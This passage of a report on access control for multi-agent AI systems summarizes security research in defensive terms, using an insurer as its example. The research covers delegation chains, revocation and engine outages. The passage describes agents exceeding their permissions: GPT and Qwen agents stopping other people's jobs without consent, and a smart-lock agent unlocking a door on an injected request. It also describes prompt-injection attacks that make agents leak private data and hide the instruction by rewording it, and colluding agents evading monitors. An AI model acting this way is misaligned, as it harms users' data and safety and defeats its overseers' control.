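The ranges cover the different database sizes and versions of the attack. Larger databases gave no consistent protection, and hiding the database's structure from the attacker helped only a little. Despite its perfect record in the earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the data about once in every 78 to 500 runs of a related test, in which the attacker told the database agent to copy the private data into the open table instead of having it emailed. Naik and colleagues estimate that even at a rate of one in 500, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days.

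The clearest evidence came from combining two of the models. In this system, a careful agent reading the database prevented more leaks than a careful orchestrator. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the other agents, the data leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had reworded the attacker's instruction, so the orchestrator saw nothing suspicious. With the models swapped, the data leaked at most once in 84 questions, and never in most versions of the test.

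Naik and colleagues recommend checking data before it enters the database, monitoring every message between agents, and alerting a person to anything suspicious. The insurer could start with the free-text fields that customers and contractors can fill in, because they let outsiders enter data without breaking into anything.

### Who looks after the whole task?

Agents can also cause harm when nobody attacks them and every request is legitimate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. The manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each coder. Each test used one of five Anthropic models for all its agents.

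In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The two goals can't both be met. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to either miss too many cases or overspend.

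The teams missed more sepsis cases than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of the same model working alone, or from the team's results on another task.

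Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders tested the whole program less often than a single agent did, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models. The difference shrank to four points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

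Two changes helped most. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work, which added 15 points. Together the changes added 32 points and were also the most reliable on the news task. The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious about their own parts, but it didn't make them test more.

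The gap did not reliably close when coders reviewed each other's work, when all of them were made responsible for safety, or when they had to report every safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. The manager knew the whole task, as an orchestrator does, but under the reporting rule it depended on coders to notice and report problems. The safety lead had to look for problems and could fix them directly.

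At the insurer, a safety lead might check whether a payment makes sense given the whole claim, while the other agents each handle one part. The experiment doesn't show what permissions such an agent should have, because all the coders could already edit the shared files. The safety lead's instructions gave it a new responsibility but no new access. An insurer that keeps its departments' data separate would have to give the lead access to data from several departments, which conflicts with least privilege. It could limit the risk by letting the lead read the relevant records and stop a payment, but not make or change one.

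Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share a resource. In one of their four settings, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% when each researcher had a separate agent, even though the separate agents could message each other. The tools also let any agent stop or shrink another person's jobs. Claude Opus 5 never did so without consent, but the GPT and Qwen agents did about four to seven times per run. A permission rule that let agents change only their own users' jobs could have prevented this.

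Adding a lead agent helped agents use the computing budget better, whether the lead controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. A lead didn't help when agents placed a group order, such as a shared meal. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that hadn't followed one user's request. With Claude Opus 5, 46% of the orders succeeded on a plain rerun and 47% when only a lead could check out. The agents had often placed the order before a colleague's message reached them, and giving one agent control of checkout didn't prevent this. A simple software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

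### What a model asks for and what the tool allows

Most of these studies measure how models behave, but a company can also control what its tools accept. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately tested the routes messages take, the signatures that authorize an action and the check a tool makes before carrying it out. In one example, an agent receives a claim that someone has approved a $100 expense and must decide whether to request the payment.

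When the final message stayed the same, changing its route made no large difference in any of 27 comparisons across four models. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, the route sometimes mattered, but the effect varied by model. This suggests that an orchestrator affects the other agents mainly through what it writes and leaves out, and less through its position at the center.

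The check at the tool had a much clearer effect. Two models, Nemotron and Llama, requested a protected action in more than half of the trials with an invalid authorization, but the tool carried out none of them. That was certain in advance, because the software rejects every invalid authorization, but it shows that a model's refusal rate can be a misleading measure of harm. The tool couldn't verify whether a validly signed claim was true, so a false claim passed if an attacker controlled enough of the authorized signers. OMNI-LEAK exploited a similar gap by using a valid permission for a purpose the employee never intended.

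Language models that monitor other agents also fail to stop some attacks. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors that inspect each action. On a coding task, the monitors cut the success rate of a compromised agent by 60 percentage points but gave no measurable protection against agents that were secretly working together. None of the four types of defense in the study worked against every attack.

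To test whether permissions should be central or local, researchers would have to keep the agents, tasks and message routes the same and change only who writes the rules and which engine decides. They could count how many harmful calls the tools carried out, how many legitimate calls the tools blocked and how long a withdrawn permission stayed in use. The insurer could run a small version by replaying a week of recorded tool calls through one central engine and through three departmental ones, although a replay wouldn't show how agents respond to a denial.

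## What happens to permissions when agents delegate to one another?

A tool that runs its own authorization checks can block an agent regardless of the orchestrator's instructions, provided it checks the right permissions. When agents delegate work to one another, it is less clear whose permissions the tool should check.

Suppose only the insurer's finance agent may make payments. A claims handler, who may read and edit claims, assigns the burst-pipe claim to an orchestrator and gives it both permissions. The orchestrator has a sub-agent check the documents and lets it read but not edit. The contractor's estimate includes a line saying that $4,800 is due today, so the sub-agent asks the finance agent to pay it. The gateway in front of the payment tool could check this request in two ways:

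| Check | Permissions it covers | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last caller | Finance agent: read, pay | Allow |
| Whole chain | Handler: read, edit. Orchestrator: read, edit. Sub-agent: read. Finance agent: read, pay | Deny |

A check on the last caller lets the money go, although nobody who passed on the request had authority to order a payment. The other check covers the delegation chain, which is the sequence of people and agents through which authority reached the agent now acting. It applies attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow when someone passes it on:

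```
A_n ⊆ G_0 ∩ G_1 ∩ … ∩ G_n
```

G_0 is the handler's set of permissions, each later G is the set of permissions at that link, and A_n is the last agent's authority for this task. In the example, only "read" is in every set, so the gateway refuses the payment.

An orchestrator may summarize the task or pass on only part of it, and the last agent may call the tool with a credential that identifies its software but not the person it works for. The tool can then confirm which agent is calling, but not whether the call still matches what the handler authorized. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem.

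Agents also tend to accept each other's requests. Reid and colleagues attribute this to training, which generally doesn't teach models to question the authority behind an instruction. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the consequences in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, using AIOS-AutoGen, software for running several agents together. They installed a web-search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it broadcast the request to the other agents, and the smart-lock agent opened the door. Injected text on a web page could make a search agent without those hidden instructions send the same request.

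Strict attenuation also blocks legitimate payments. Claims handlers aren't allowed to make payments, so no chain that starts with a handler can end in a payment. The insurer could give handlers a narrow right to order payments, for example up to $500 on an approved invoice for their own claims, and the orchestrator could pass that right down. Alternatively, the request could reach finance as information only, and someone there with authority to pay would start a new chain. Finance would have to confirm the invoice from its own records, because the sub-agent's request doesn't prove that the invoice is valid.

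### When delegation cannot add authority

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that delegation can't add authority if certain conditions hold. They define a grant by the effects it allows, such as "disclose this summary to Alice", and not by the tools it covers. A grant γ has a set of allowed effects C, a set of obligations O that someone must meet first, such as an approval, a set of constraints X on which sources may fill in missing details, and validity conditions Δ, such as a deadline. A delegated grant γ′ is no wider than γ when:

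```
γ′ ≤ γ   if   C′ ⊆ C,   O ⊆ O′,   X ⊆ X′,   Δ′ ⇒ Δ
```

So a delegate may have fewer allowed effects and more obligations than its delegator, but never more allowed effects or fewer obligations. The theorem is that if every step in a chain starting from a grant γ_0 satisfies this definition, and an enforcement point verifies every credential and tests every call against the grant, then every grant in the chain is no wider than γ_0 and no call can get permission for an effect outside C_0. The proof is by induction. The orchestrator's grant is no wider than the handler's, and the sub-agent's is no wider than the orchestrator's, so the sub-agent's is no wider than the handler's, and so on.

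The conditions are demanding, and current systems break several of them:

| Condition | How real systems break it |
| --- | --- |
| Authority arrives only in signed grants, never in ordinary messages | Agents act on each other's plain-language requests, as the smart-lock agent did |
| The credential lists the permitted effects | Many credentials carry only a scope name, such as "may send mail" |
| Every effect passes an enforcement point that tests the grant | Some tools can be reached without any authentication |
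| The enforcement point can interpret every restriction | MCP and A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, have no standard fields for these restrictions |

Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, about 41% of which exposed their tools without authentication. Researchers tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. An insurer's internal servers may be better protected, but the theorem fails for any tool that lacks a check.

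The theorem also limits only what the enforcement points permit. It limits what tools actually do only if each tool does no more than its description states. If a supplier updates a photo-assessment tool so that it forwards the photographs to another company, the insurer's engine will keep approving calls under the old description. Wei and Xiong propose signed descriptions tied to a version of the tool, with a new authorization whenever the description changes. They acknowledge that descriptions of outside services can only be estimates.

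Nor does attenuation control totals. Suppose the orchestrator may spend $500 on the claim and gives two sub-agents a $500 limit each. Neither limit is wider than the orchestrator's, but together the sub-agents can spend $1,000. Wei and Xiong's remedy is a shared ledger that reserves money before each payment and always keeps:

```
reserved + spent ≤ budget
```

If two sub-agents share a $500 budget and one reserves $320 for the plumber, the other can reserve at most $180. Checking the balance and reserving the money have to happen as a single step, or both agents could see the full $500 and claim it. A payment keeps the same identifier when an agent retries it after a timeout, so the ledger doesn't count it twice and the bank can recognize the duplicate. Someone could still split a job into ten tasks with a $500 budget each, so the person or department behind the tasks also needs a budget.

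In Wei and Xiong's model, a lasting grant may cover reading and reversible changes, but payments and disclosures need fresh human approval because nobody can undo them. They specify the model but do not measure it in operation.

### Tokens that record a chain and tokens that shrink

OAuth token exchange lets an agent trade a token at the company's authorization server for a new one that names both the user and the agent acting for that user. After two exchanges, the sub-agent's token might contain:

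```
user:    claims handler
actor:   sub-agent, preceded by orchestrator
scope:   claims.read, claims.edit
```

This is a good record of who delegated to whom, but the token still includes the permission to edit, which the sub-agent was supposed to lose. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that the standard can also restrict who may act for whom, but doesn't make the infrastructure calculate a narrower scope at each step. The orchestrator could request a narrower token itself, but because it is a model, an injected instruction might stop it from doing so.

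A token's contents are also fixed once the server issues it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that this suits stable services better than agents that start other agents while running, because each further delegation needs another nested token. They store delegations as links in a graph of relationships, using OpenFGA, an open-source system modeled on Google's Zanzibar. At each request, the system checks that the links from user to agent exist and that any conditions on them, such as "expires in 10 seconds", are met. If an administrator deletes a link, the change takes effect at the next request. However, every decision depends on the graph being available and up to date.

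Macaroons are tokens that anyone can narrow and nobody can widen. The service that issues one keeps a secret key K and calculates a tag with HMAC, a function that is easy to compute but not to reverse. Each added restriction produces a new tag from the old one:

```
t_0 = HMAC(K, token identifier)
t_1 = HMAC(t_0, "read only")
t_2 = HMAC(t_1, "burst-pipe claim only")
```

The orchestrator holds t_0, adds "read only" and gives the sub-agent t_1. The sub-agent can add the claim restriction before passing the token on, but it can't remove "read only" because it can't recover t_0 from t_1. When the token returns to the service, the service recalculates the tags from K and the listed restrictions. A mismatch means somebody has altered the list.

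*AIP* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, using an append-only token to which each delegation adds a signed block of about 340–380 bytes with its own rules. The token system rejected all 600 attempted attacks, including chains that were too long and attempts to evade the audit record, which only the chained tokens caught. In a test with live agents, the system added 2.35 milliseconds, or less than 0.1% of the total time.

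The service that receives an *AIP* token has to evaluate the rules in every block. *InterSAGE* (2026) instead writes the limits into the agent's credential as sets when the credential is issued, so each later check only has to intersect the sets and verify signatures. Sets are simpler to check and harder to misread, but rules can express more, such as a payment limit that depends on the type of claim.

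Agents from different suppliers use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to send each other tasks. Its signed card establishes who an agent is but doesn't limit the authority another agent passes to it. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, reports that A2A also loses the identity of the originating agent after several handovers. A compromised agent in the middle can keep a credential it was only meant to forward and reuse it later. *A2ABreak* recommends credentials that work only for a named recipient and only with the sender's own key. Macaroons need this protection too, since anyone who steals a copy gets whatever authority its restrictions still allow.

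An extension called cA2A adds to A2A credentials that shrink at each handover and a linked record of the handovers. According to Wei and Xiong, its developers checked whether permissions narrowed as required across 5,400 delegation chains. The system rejected credentials replayed within a chain or spliced from one chain into another. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per handover, so speed is not a serious obstacle. But the developers generated the chains themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often agents in real use start with too broad a grant.

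### A four-party reimbursement test

A chain of delegations can have valid signatures throughout and still carry more authority than its first link allowed. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) shows this with a medical reimbursement that passes through a client program, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. The test used only synthetic data, and its parties stand for separate organizations, but three departments in one organization could build the same workflow.

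Each request carried evidence of its direct sender and a description of the authorized reimbursement, including the amount, the beneficiary and the expected chain of participants. An HMAC under a shared key protected the description. Each agent also signed the request it sent to the next, and the receiving agent refused to act if any check failed.

The researchers tried 15 kinds of tampering, and the system rejected 14, including false senders, altered amounts, unexpected participants, replayed requests and expired evidence. The exception was an added permission. In a test of the chain check alone, the researchers added "approve reimbursement" to the scope that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's. The check confirmed that the right participants appeared in the right order but didn't compare each participant's permissions with those of the one before it. An outsider without the shared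 key could not have exploited this in the full system, because the HMAC would no longer match.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the hospital's agent the shared key and had it act dishonestly. It raised the maximum reimbursement from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the evidence, added its own legitimate entry to the chain and signed the request. Every check passed, including the insurance application's own. The HMAC proved that a holder of the key had produced the evidence, but not that the originator had agreed to it.

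The weakness is the shared key. If claims, finance and personnel all sign delegation records with one company key, a compromised agent in personnel that can use the key could forge a grant of permissions from claims to itself. If each department had its own key, finance could verify that claims had signed the original limit. Donno and colleagues also recommend tokens whose permissions intermediaries can narrow but not expand.

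The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays. The system also rejected all 500 attack attempts, but these were five attacks run 100 times each on deterministic software, so the repetitions provide little evidence about how it would handle other attacks.

### Permissions that are harmful in combination

Narrowing each agent's permissions doesn't prevent two permitted actions from causing harm together. Muruaga's design therefore passes a list of forbidden combinations down the chain. A scope S consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D and prohibited pairs of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the infrastructure combines the parent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

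```
S_1 ⊓ S_2 = (R_1 ∩ R_2,  A_1 ∩ A_2,  D_1 ∩ D_2,  X_1 ∪ X_2)
```

When agents delegate work, they can remove permissions and add prohibitions, but not the reverse. If the claims department prohibits emailing outsiders after reading medical reports, and finance prohibits posting to a website after reading bank details, an agent that receives work through both departments must follow both rules. A gateway outside the model records the session's actions, so it can also block longer sequences. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, copy it into a new document and send that document to a colleague's account. This breaks no rule about pairs of actions but can match a prohibited sequence of three.

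Muruaga tested this against a model that an attacker already controlled. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the model had no chance to resist:

| Test | Attack success without the system | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records or settings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
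| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harm from a single action | 100% | 60.4% |

InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, supplied a fixed attack for each case here. The last row reflects the limits of the method, which prohibits combinations of actions and so has nothing to prohibit when a single permitted action does the damage, such as a payment to the wrong account.

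The protection also depends on the list being complete. When Muruaga removed one prohibited pair of actions, the success rate of data theft attacks in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. Each of the four AgentDojo settings needed three to seven pairs and two to eight longer sequences, so a department could plausibly write its own list, but it would have to think of every harmful combination in advance. An attacker can also evade the list by splitting the actions between two sessions, because the history resets with each session.

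The share of ordinary tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved them. Most of the evidence concerns a single agent's tool calls. The evidence on delegation comes from 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the system made the expected decision in every scenario.

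Ji and colleagues' SEAgent, by contrast, examines the path by which information reached a tool. It builds a graph of every user, agent, tool and database involved in a request, with an arrow for each message or result. Each one has labels, such as whether its content comes from a verified source. One rule reads, in simplified form:

```
deny   agent A → anything → tool B
if     A is unverified  and  B is more than low-sensitivity
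```

In the smart-lock case, the path runs from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call. A check on the lock agent alone would have allowed it. Similar rules cover text from outside databases and tools.

SEAgent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% without protection to zero and stopped every attack on InjecAgent. But both benchmarks test prompt injection against a single agent. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks that pass from agent to agent and relied on the smart-lock case study. They also ran tasks with five and nine agents to measure speed and task success, but with the labels and rules switched off. It is therefore unknown how many legitimate handovers the rules would block in a group of agents.

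For single agents, the false-denial rate was zero on tasks with one or two tools and about 5% on tasks with three or more. Both wrongly blocked tasks involved Wikipedia, which the researchers had labeled unverified. The insurer would have this problem constantly, because almost every payment starts with an invoice from outside, and a rule that forbids sensitive actions after reading unverified text would block it. SEAgent can ask a person instead of denying the call, but each of those payments would then need approval. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, whereas Cedar denies it.

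### Withdrawing one delegation

Agents often share helpers, so withdrawing authority from one can affect others. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as links in a graph and calculate which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a link. They studied agents run by different organizations as well as by one, and the same errors can arise between the insurer's departments:

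| Delegations before the withdrawal | Who should lose authority | Common error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims and finance orchestrators both use a document reader, which uses an archive agent. Claims withdraws. | Nobody, because finance still authorizes the reader | Stopping everything below the withdrawn link disables both agents |
| Only the claims orchestrator uses the reader, which has delegated to an agent in finance. Claims withdraws. | The reader and the finance agent | A shutdown limited to the claims department misses the finance agent |
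| Both orchestrators use the reader. Both withdraw at once. | The reader and everything that depends on it | Calculating each withdrawal separately stops nobody |

If G is the graph, e is the withdrawn link and reach(G) is the set of agents that authority can reach from a trusted starting point, then the agents to stop are:

```
T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

When a delegation link is withdrawn, an agent loses the permission if all its routes back to a starting point used that link. If several links are withdrawn at once, the system has to remove them all before it calculates which agents lose the permission.

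Liu and colleagues ran each of 25 workflow and input combinations 20 times on LangGraph. In 13 of the 25, an agent received authority from more than one other agent. The calculation preserved shared agents' authority in all 320 cases where stopping everything below the link would have removed it. The workflows were real programs, but the withdrawals were simulated, so the figures don't show how often a company would encounter these cases.

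The method assumes that one surviving route is enough to keep a permission. If finance requires approval from two departments, one withdrawal should stop the agent, but the formula would leave it running. The method also doesn't handle withdrawals that arrive late. An engine that hasn't received the withdrawal will keep allowing calls, just as it does with a cached permission.

The document reader should stay active for finance but stop working on the burst-pipe claim. The engine can tell the two tasks apart if each call carries the chain for its own task, because only the claims chain now contains a withdrawn link. An engine that checks only whether the reader still has valid authority can't tell them apart.

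Sometimes nobody has withdrawn anything, but an agent further up the chain is no longer trustworthy. Suppose an attacker takes control of the orchestrator at 10:00. The sub-agent's credential is still valid, and so is the finance agent's. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the authority an agent received, D, from the authority it may use at time t, E:

```
E(t) ⊆ D
```

An alert about the orchestrator reduces E for the agents that depend on it but leaves D unchanged, so the insurer can restore their permissions without issuing new credentials. Alerts also travel upward, so if the sub-agent reads a malicious estimate, the engine re-examines the orchestrator's work on that claim but doesn't restrict its work on other claims. An affected agent may continue in a restricted mode, for example with permission to read but not pay. If information about an agent's condition is missing or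 out of date, the engine denies the request.

Khan and Syed illustrate the design with worked examples but report no measurements of it. The design also relies on something else to detect the compromise. If the alert comes at 10:30, it is too late to recover a payment that the bank completed at 10:10.

### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

A sub-agent may keep running after its orchestrator has stopped. Reid and colleagues describe this as a gap in how an organization manages its agents' lifecycles and identities. Their main control is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that shuts down also sends its sub-agents a stop signal. They add limits on how long an agent can run, how many sub-agents there can be, and how many calls and resources those sub-agents can use.

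The time limits matter most after an orchestrator crashes, because it can no longer stop its sub-agents. If it leaves eight sub-agents running, each making 20 calls a minute, a 15-minute limit still allows 2,400 calls. A ceiling of 100 calls for the whole task would stop them within a minute. The platform that runs the agents could also keep its own record of which agent started which, and stop the sub-agents whenever the agent that started them disappears.

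Reid and colleagues warn that an agent lacking a permission might also get around the rules by configuring and starting a new agent that has it, then assigning the forbidden action to that agent. Attenuation prevents this if the infrastructure sets the new agent's permissions, but not if the parent agent can choose them from a menu. Reid and colleagues also recommend fresh authorization for every privileged action, especially after a handover, a delay or a retry. Otherwise, a delayed request could complete hours after the handler closed the claim.

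An agent's work can continue after the agent is stopped. In Wei and Xiong's model, revocation blocks new actions and supports cancelling those already under way, but it can't recall information that someone has received. If a sub-agent has already emailed the customer's file to an outside firm, revoking its credential prevents further emails but doesn't retrieve the file.

### How delegation weakens central and departmental engines

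When agents delegate, a central permission engine may receive only the last caller's identity, even though it is meant to have a view of everything. If the engine checks only calls to tools, the sub-agent's message to the finance agent never passes through it. The engine receives a payment request with the finance agent's valid token, finds a rule that permits the payment, and allows the request.

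Even if the insurer sent messages between agents through the gateway and attached the signed chain to every tool call, agents could still influence each other through shared files. The sub-agent might write "payment of $4,800 due today" in the claim's notes, and the finance agent might read the note an hour later, without either agent sending a message. SEAgent's graph would connect each agent to its own file tool but not the note's writer to its reader. The engine would need to track where the text in the notes came from, or the finance agent would have to treat every note as information that can't authorize a payment.

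Two departmental engines can make the same mistake as one central engine by approving each step separately. The claims engine confirms that the sub-agent may contact finance, and finance's engine confirms that the finance agent may pay. OMNI-LEAK worked similarly, since every agent in it used a permission that was valid on its own.

Departments also face a difficulty that a single engine largely avoids, because they may read the same delegated scope differently. To the claims department, "edit claim" might mean changing notes and dates. In finance's software, it might include changing the account that receives the payment. Wei and Xiong show that translation between systems can widen permission even when every engine follows its rules. Suppose claims grants permission to edit a claim "except the payee", and finance's engine has no field for exceptions. If finance drops the exception, then:

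```
[finance's version] ⊇ [claims' original]
```

The brackets stand for the set of effects each version permits. Dropping a permission in translation makes an agent less useful, but dropping a restriction gives it more authority than anyone granted. An engine should therefore refuse a delegation that contains a restriction it can't interpret. Wei and Xiong also suggest sending a short digital fingerprint of the original restrictions with each request, so that the receiving engine can detect whether any are missing. The request would also include the version of the grant, so that the engine can reject a grant that someone has since withdrawn.

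Shared limits are harder to divide. If the burst-pipe claim has a $500 budget and the claims and finance departments each keep their own count, their agents can spend $1,000 in total without breaking either department's rule. The departments could split the budget in advance, say $200 and $300, but then a $320 payment would fail even if nobody had spent anything. Otherwise both engines have to reserve money in the same ledger, and neither can approve a payment while that ledger is unavailable.

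## What happens when the central permission system fails or is compromised?

Like the shared ledger, a central policy engine can stop agents across the company when it is unavailable. An engine that works 99.9% of the time is down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails closed, meaning no call goes through without a decision, all 300 of the insurer's agents stop together and lose 12,960 agent-minutes of work that month (43.2 × 300).

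Ten engines of the same quality, each serving 30 agents, lose just as much work, because each of them is also down for 43 minutes. If they fail independently, though, they are rarely down at the same time:

| In a 30-day month | One engine | Ten independent engines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss of work | 12,960 agent-minutes | 12,960 agent-minutes |
| Time with at least some agents stopped | 43 minutes | 7 hours 10 minutes |
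| Time with more than 30 agents stopped | 43 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time with all 300 agents stopped | 43 minutes | Practically none |

Splitting the permission engine by department makes failures smaller but more frequent. This helps if employees can cover for 30 stopped agents but not for 300. But calls between departments become less reliable. A claims agent requesting a finance record needs both departments' engines, so outages of either one would block it for a total of about 86 minutes a month.

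Adding a spare central engine can protect against outages better than splitting the system. If either of two central engines can decide any request and they fail independently, both are down at the same time for less than three seconds a month. Sharma and Shah warn that such calculations hold only if failures are independent enough, because two services in the same region with the same data can fail from one cause. If a tenth of each engine's downtime came from a shared cause, both would be down together for about four minutes a month.

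A backup can fail along with the system it backs up, as happened at a Google data center in the UK in October 2026. The site lost its main power supply, and two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have started the generators. According to Google Cloud (2026), both ran the same logic and read the same sensors, which detected voltage on a second supply line that engineers had disconnected from the site for repairs. Neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out. The disruption lasted more than six hours and spread to neighboring zones, where redirected work used up the available capacity.

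### How one policy record stopped Google Cloud worldwide

On June 12, 2025, a Google Cloud system that checked requests separately in each region failed in all of them at once. No AI agent caused the outage. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full.

Service Control checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within limits such as quotas. Each region runs its own copy, which reads its rules from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, any change to the rules reaches every region's database almost instantly.

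1. On May 29, Google added a new quota check and released the code region by region. The release revealed no problem, because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, someone or some process entered a policy change with unintended blank fields. The databases copied it worldwide within seconds.
3. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed. It then restarted, read them again and crashed again.
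4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had turned off the faulty check everywhere, using an off switch that Google had built for it. Smaller regions recovered first.
5. In the large Iowa region, the restarting copies all went to the same database at once and overloaded it. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The incident lasted three hours, according to Google's preliminary notice, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). The outage also took down the system Google uses to report outages, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud.

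Google could still verify who its users were during the outage, but it couldn't determine what they were allowed to do. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), from the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that the same request could succeed in one region, time out in another and be refused in a third. ThousandEyes' tests of Spotify were refused throughout, probably because some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a lack of permissions. According to BTW Media, services that were already running were disrupted less than requests that needed a new permission decision.

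Google had spread its engines across the world and released the new code in stages, but it sent the rule data everywhere at once. Separate engines protected Google against a hardware failure in one region, but not against a bad record that all of them read. The insurer's three departmental engines would have the same weakness because each keeps a copy of head office's minimum rules, though a faulty rule that only the claims department uses would stop only the claims engine.

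A smaller incident in February 2026 had a similar cause. Google Cloud changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models, and customers of every model got more errors for almost two hours.

### Should agents stop or continue without the engine?

An engine that fails open lets calls through when it can't check them. If the insurer's 300 agents each make 20 calls a minute, a 43.2-minute outage would let through about 259,000 unchecked calls. The insurer has to weigh that against the 12,960 agent-minutes of work it would lose if the engine failed closed and blocked the calls instead.

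An attacker might also cause the outage. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a service that carries out agents' approved actions and fails closed whenever it can't check for revoked permissions. This prevents the attack Ellison warned of, in which blocking updates keeps a revoked certificate in use. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) also fails closed, but acknowledges that an attacker who keeps the connection cut could then halt every agent in the affected zone. It recommends backup connections in different places. Failing closed limits such an attacker to stopping work, which is usually a lesser harm than theft for an insurer but might not be for a hospital.

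Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a real engine that has to save each decision in a log before it returns an answer. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as crashing the database, freezing it, cutting its network connection and filling its storage. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log exactly once.

A slow database left nearly as many requests without a decision as a crashed one. When the database crashed, only 8% of the requests sent during the fault got a decision. When Shaw instead delayed each message to and from the database by 50 milliseconds, only 12% did, because requests timed out while waiting their turn to write to the log. An engine that works correctly can therefore still be unavailable if something it depends on slows down.

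Shaw then sent 17,810 calls through the software that connects agents to the engine. No call set to fail closed ran without a recorded approval. Calls set to fail open went ahead during the faults, and the software marked each one that ran without a decision. In the tests with a database crash, the software refused 199 fail-closed calls and let 62 fail-open calls run unchecked.

Oathpost fails open by default. Unless a company changes this setting, a crash of the engine lets through forbidden calls that it would normally block. An agent's role can make the organization's default stricter but not looser, so if the insurer's head office chose to fail closed, no department could undo that choice.

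All the tests ran on one laptop, and none checked whether a rule that forbids a call still blocks it during a fault. In these tests, the engine could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer without long delays, because each customer's decisions go into a single ordered log. The insurer's agents would need 100 a second. To an agent, a refusal from an overloaded engine looks the same as an outage. Four customers with separate engines and logs completed about three times as many decisions in total, so one log per department would help.

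Tests like Shaw's are still uncommon. For example, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a study of agents whose permission is withdrawn during a task, did not test outages of the service that issues permissions.

An organization can also choose separately for each type of action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a permission system for robots controlled by language models, blocks ordinary actions when a check fails. But it can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or asking a person for help. The insurer might divide its agents' actions like this:

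| Action | While the engine is unavailable |
| --- | --- |
| Stop an agent, or ask an employee for help | Always allow |
| Look up a repair firm's opening hours | Allow and record |
| Read a customer's file | Allow until the cached permission expires, then block |
| Pay money or email an outside firm | Block, and let an employee handle urgent cases |

If a burst pipe is flooding a kitchen during an outage, a claims employee can still call the plumber and ask finance to pay. This works only if the insurer has enough employees on duty who can do the task without the agents.

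After its outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control so that its parts fail open. Failing open makes sense for a quota check, where the worst result may be that a customer overuses a service for an hour, but it would be a poor choice for the insurer's payment rules.

### A simulated outage in three hospitals

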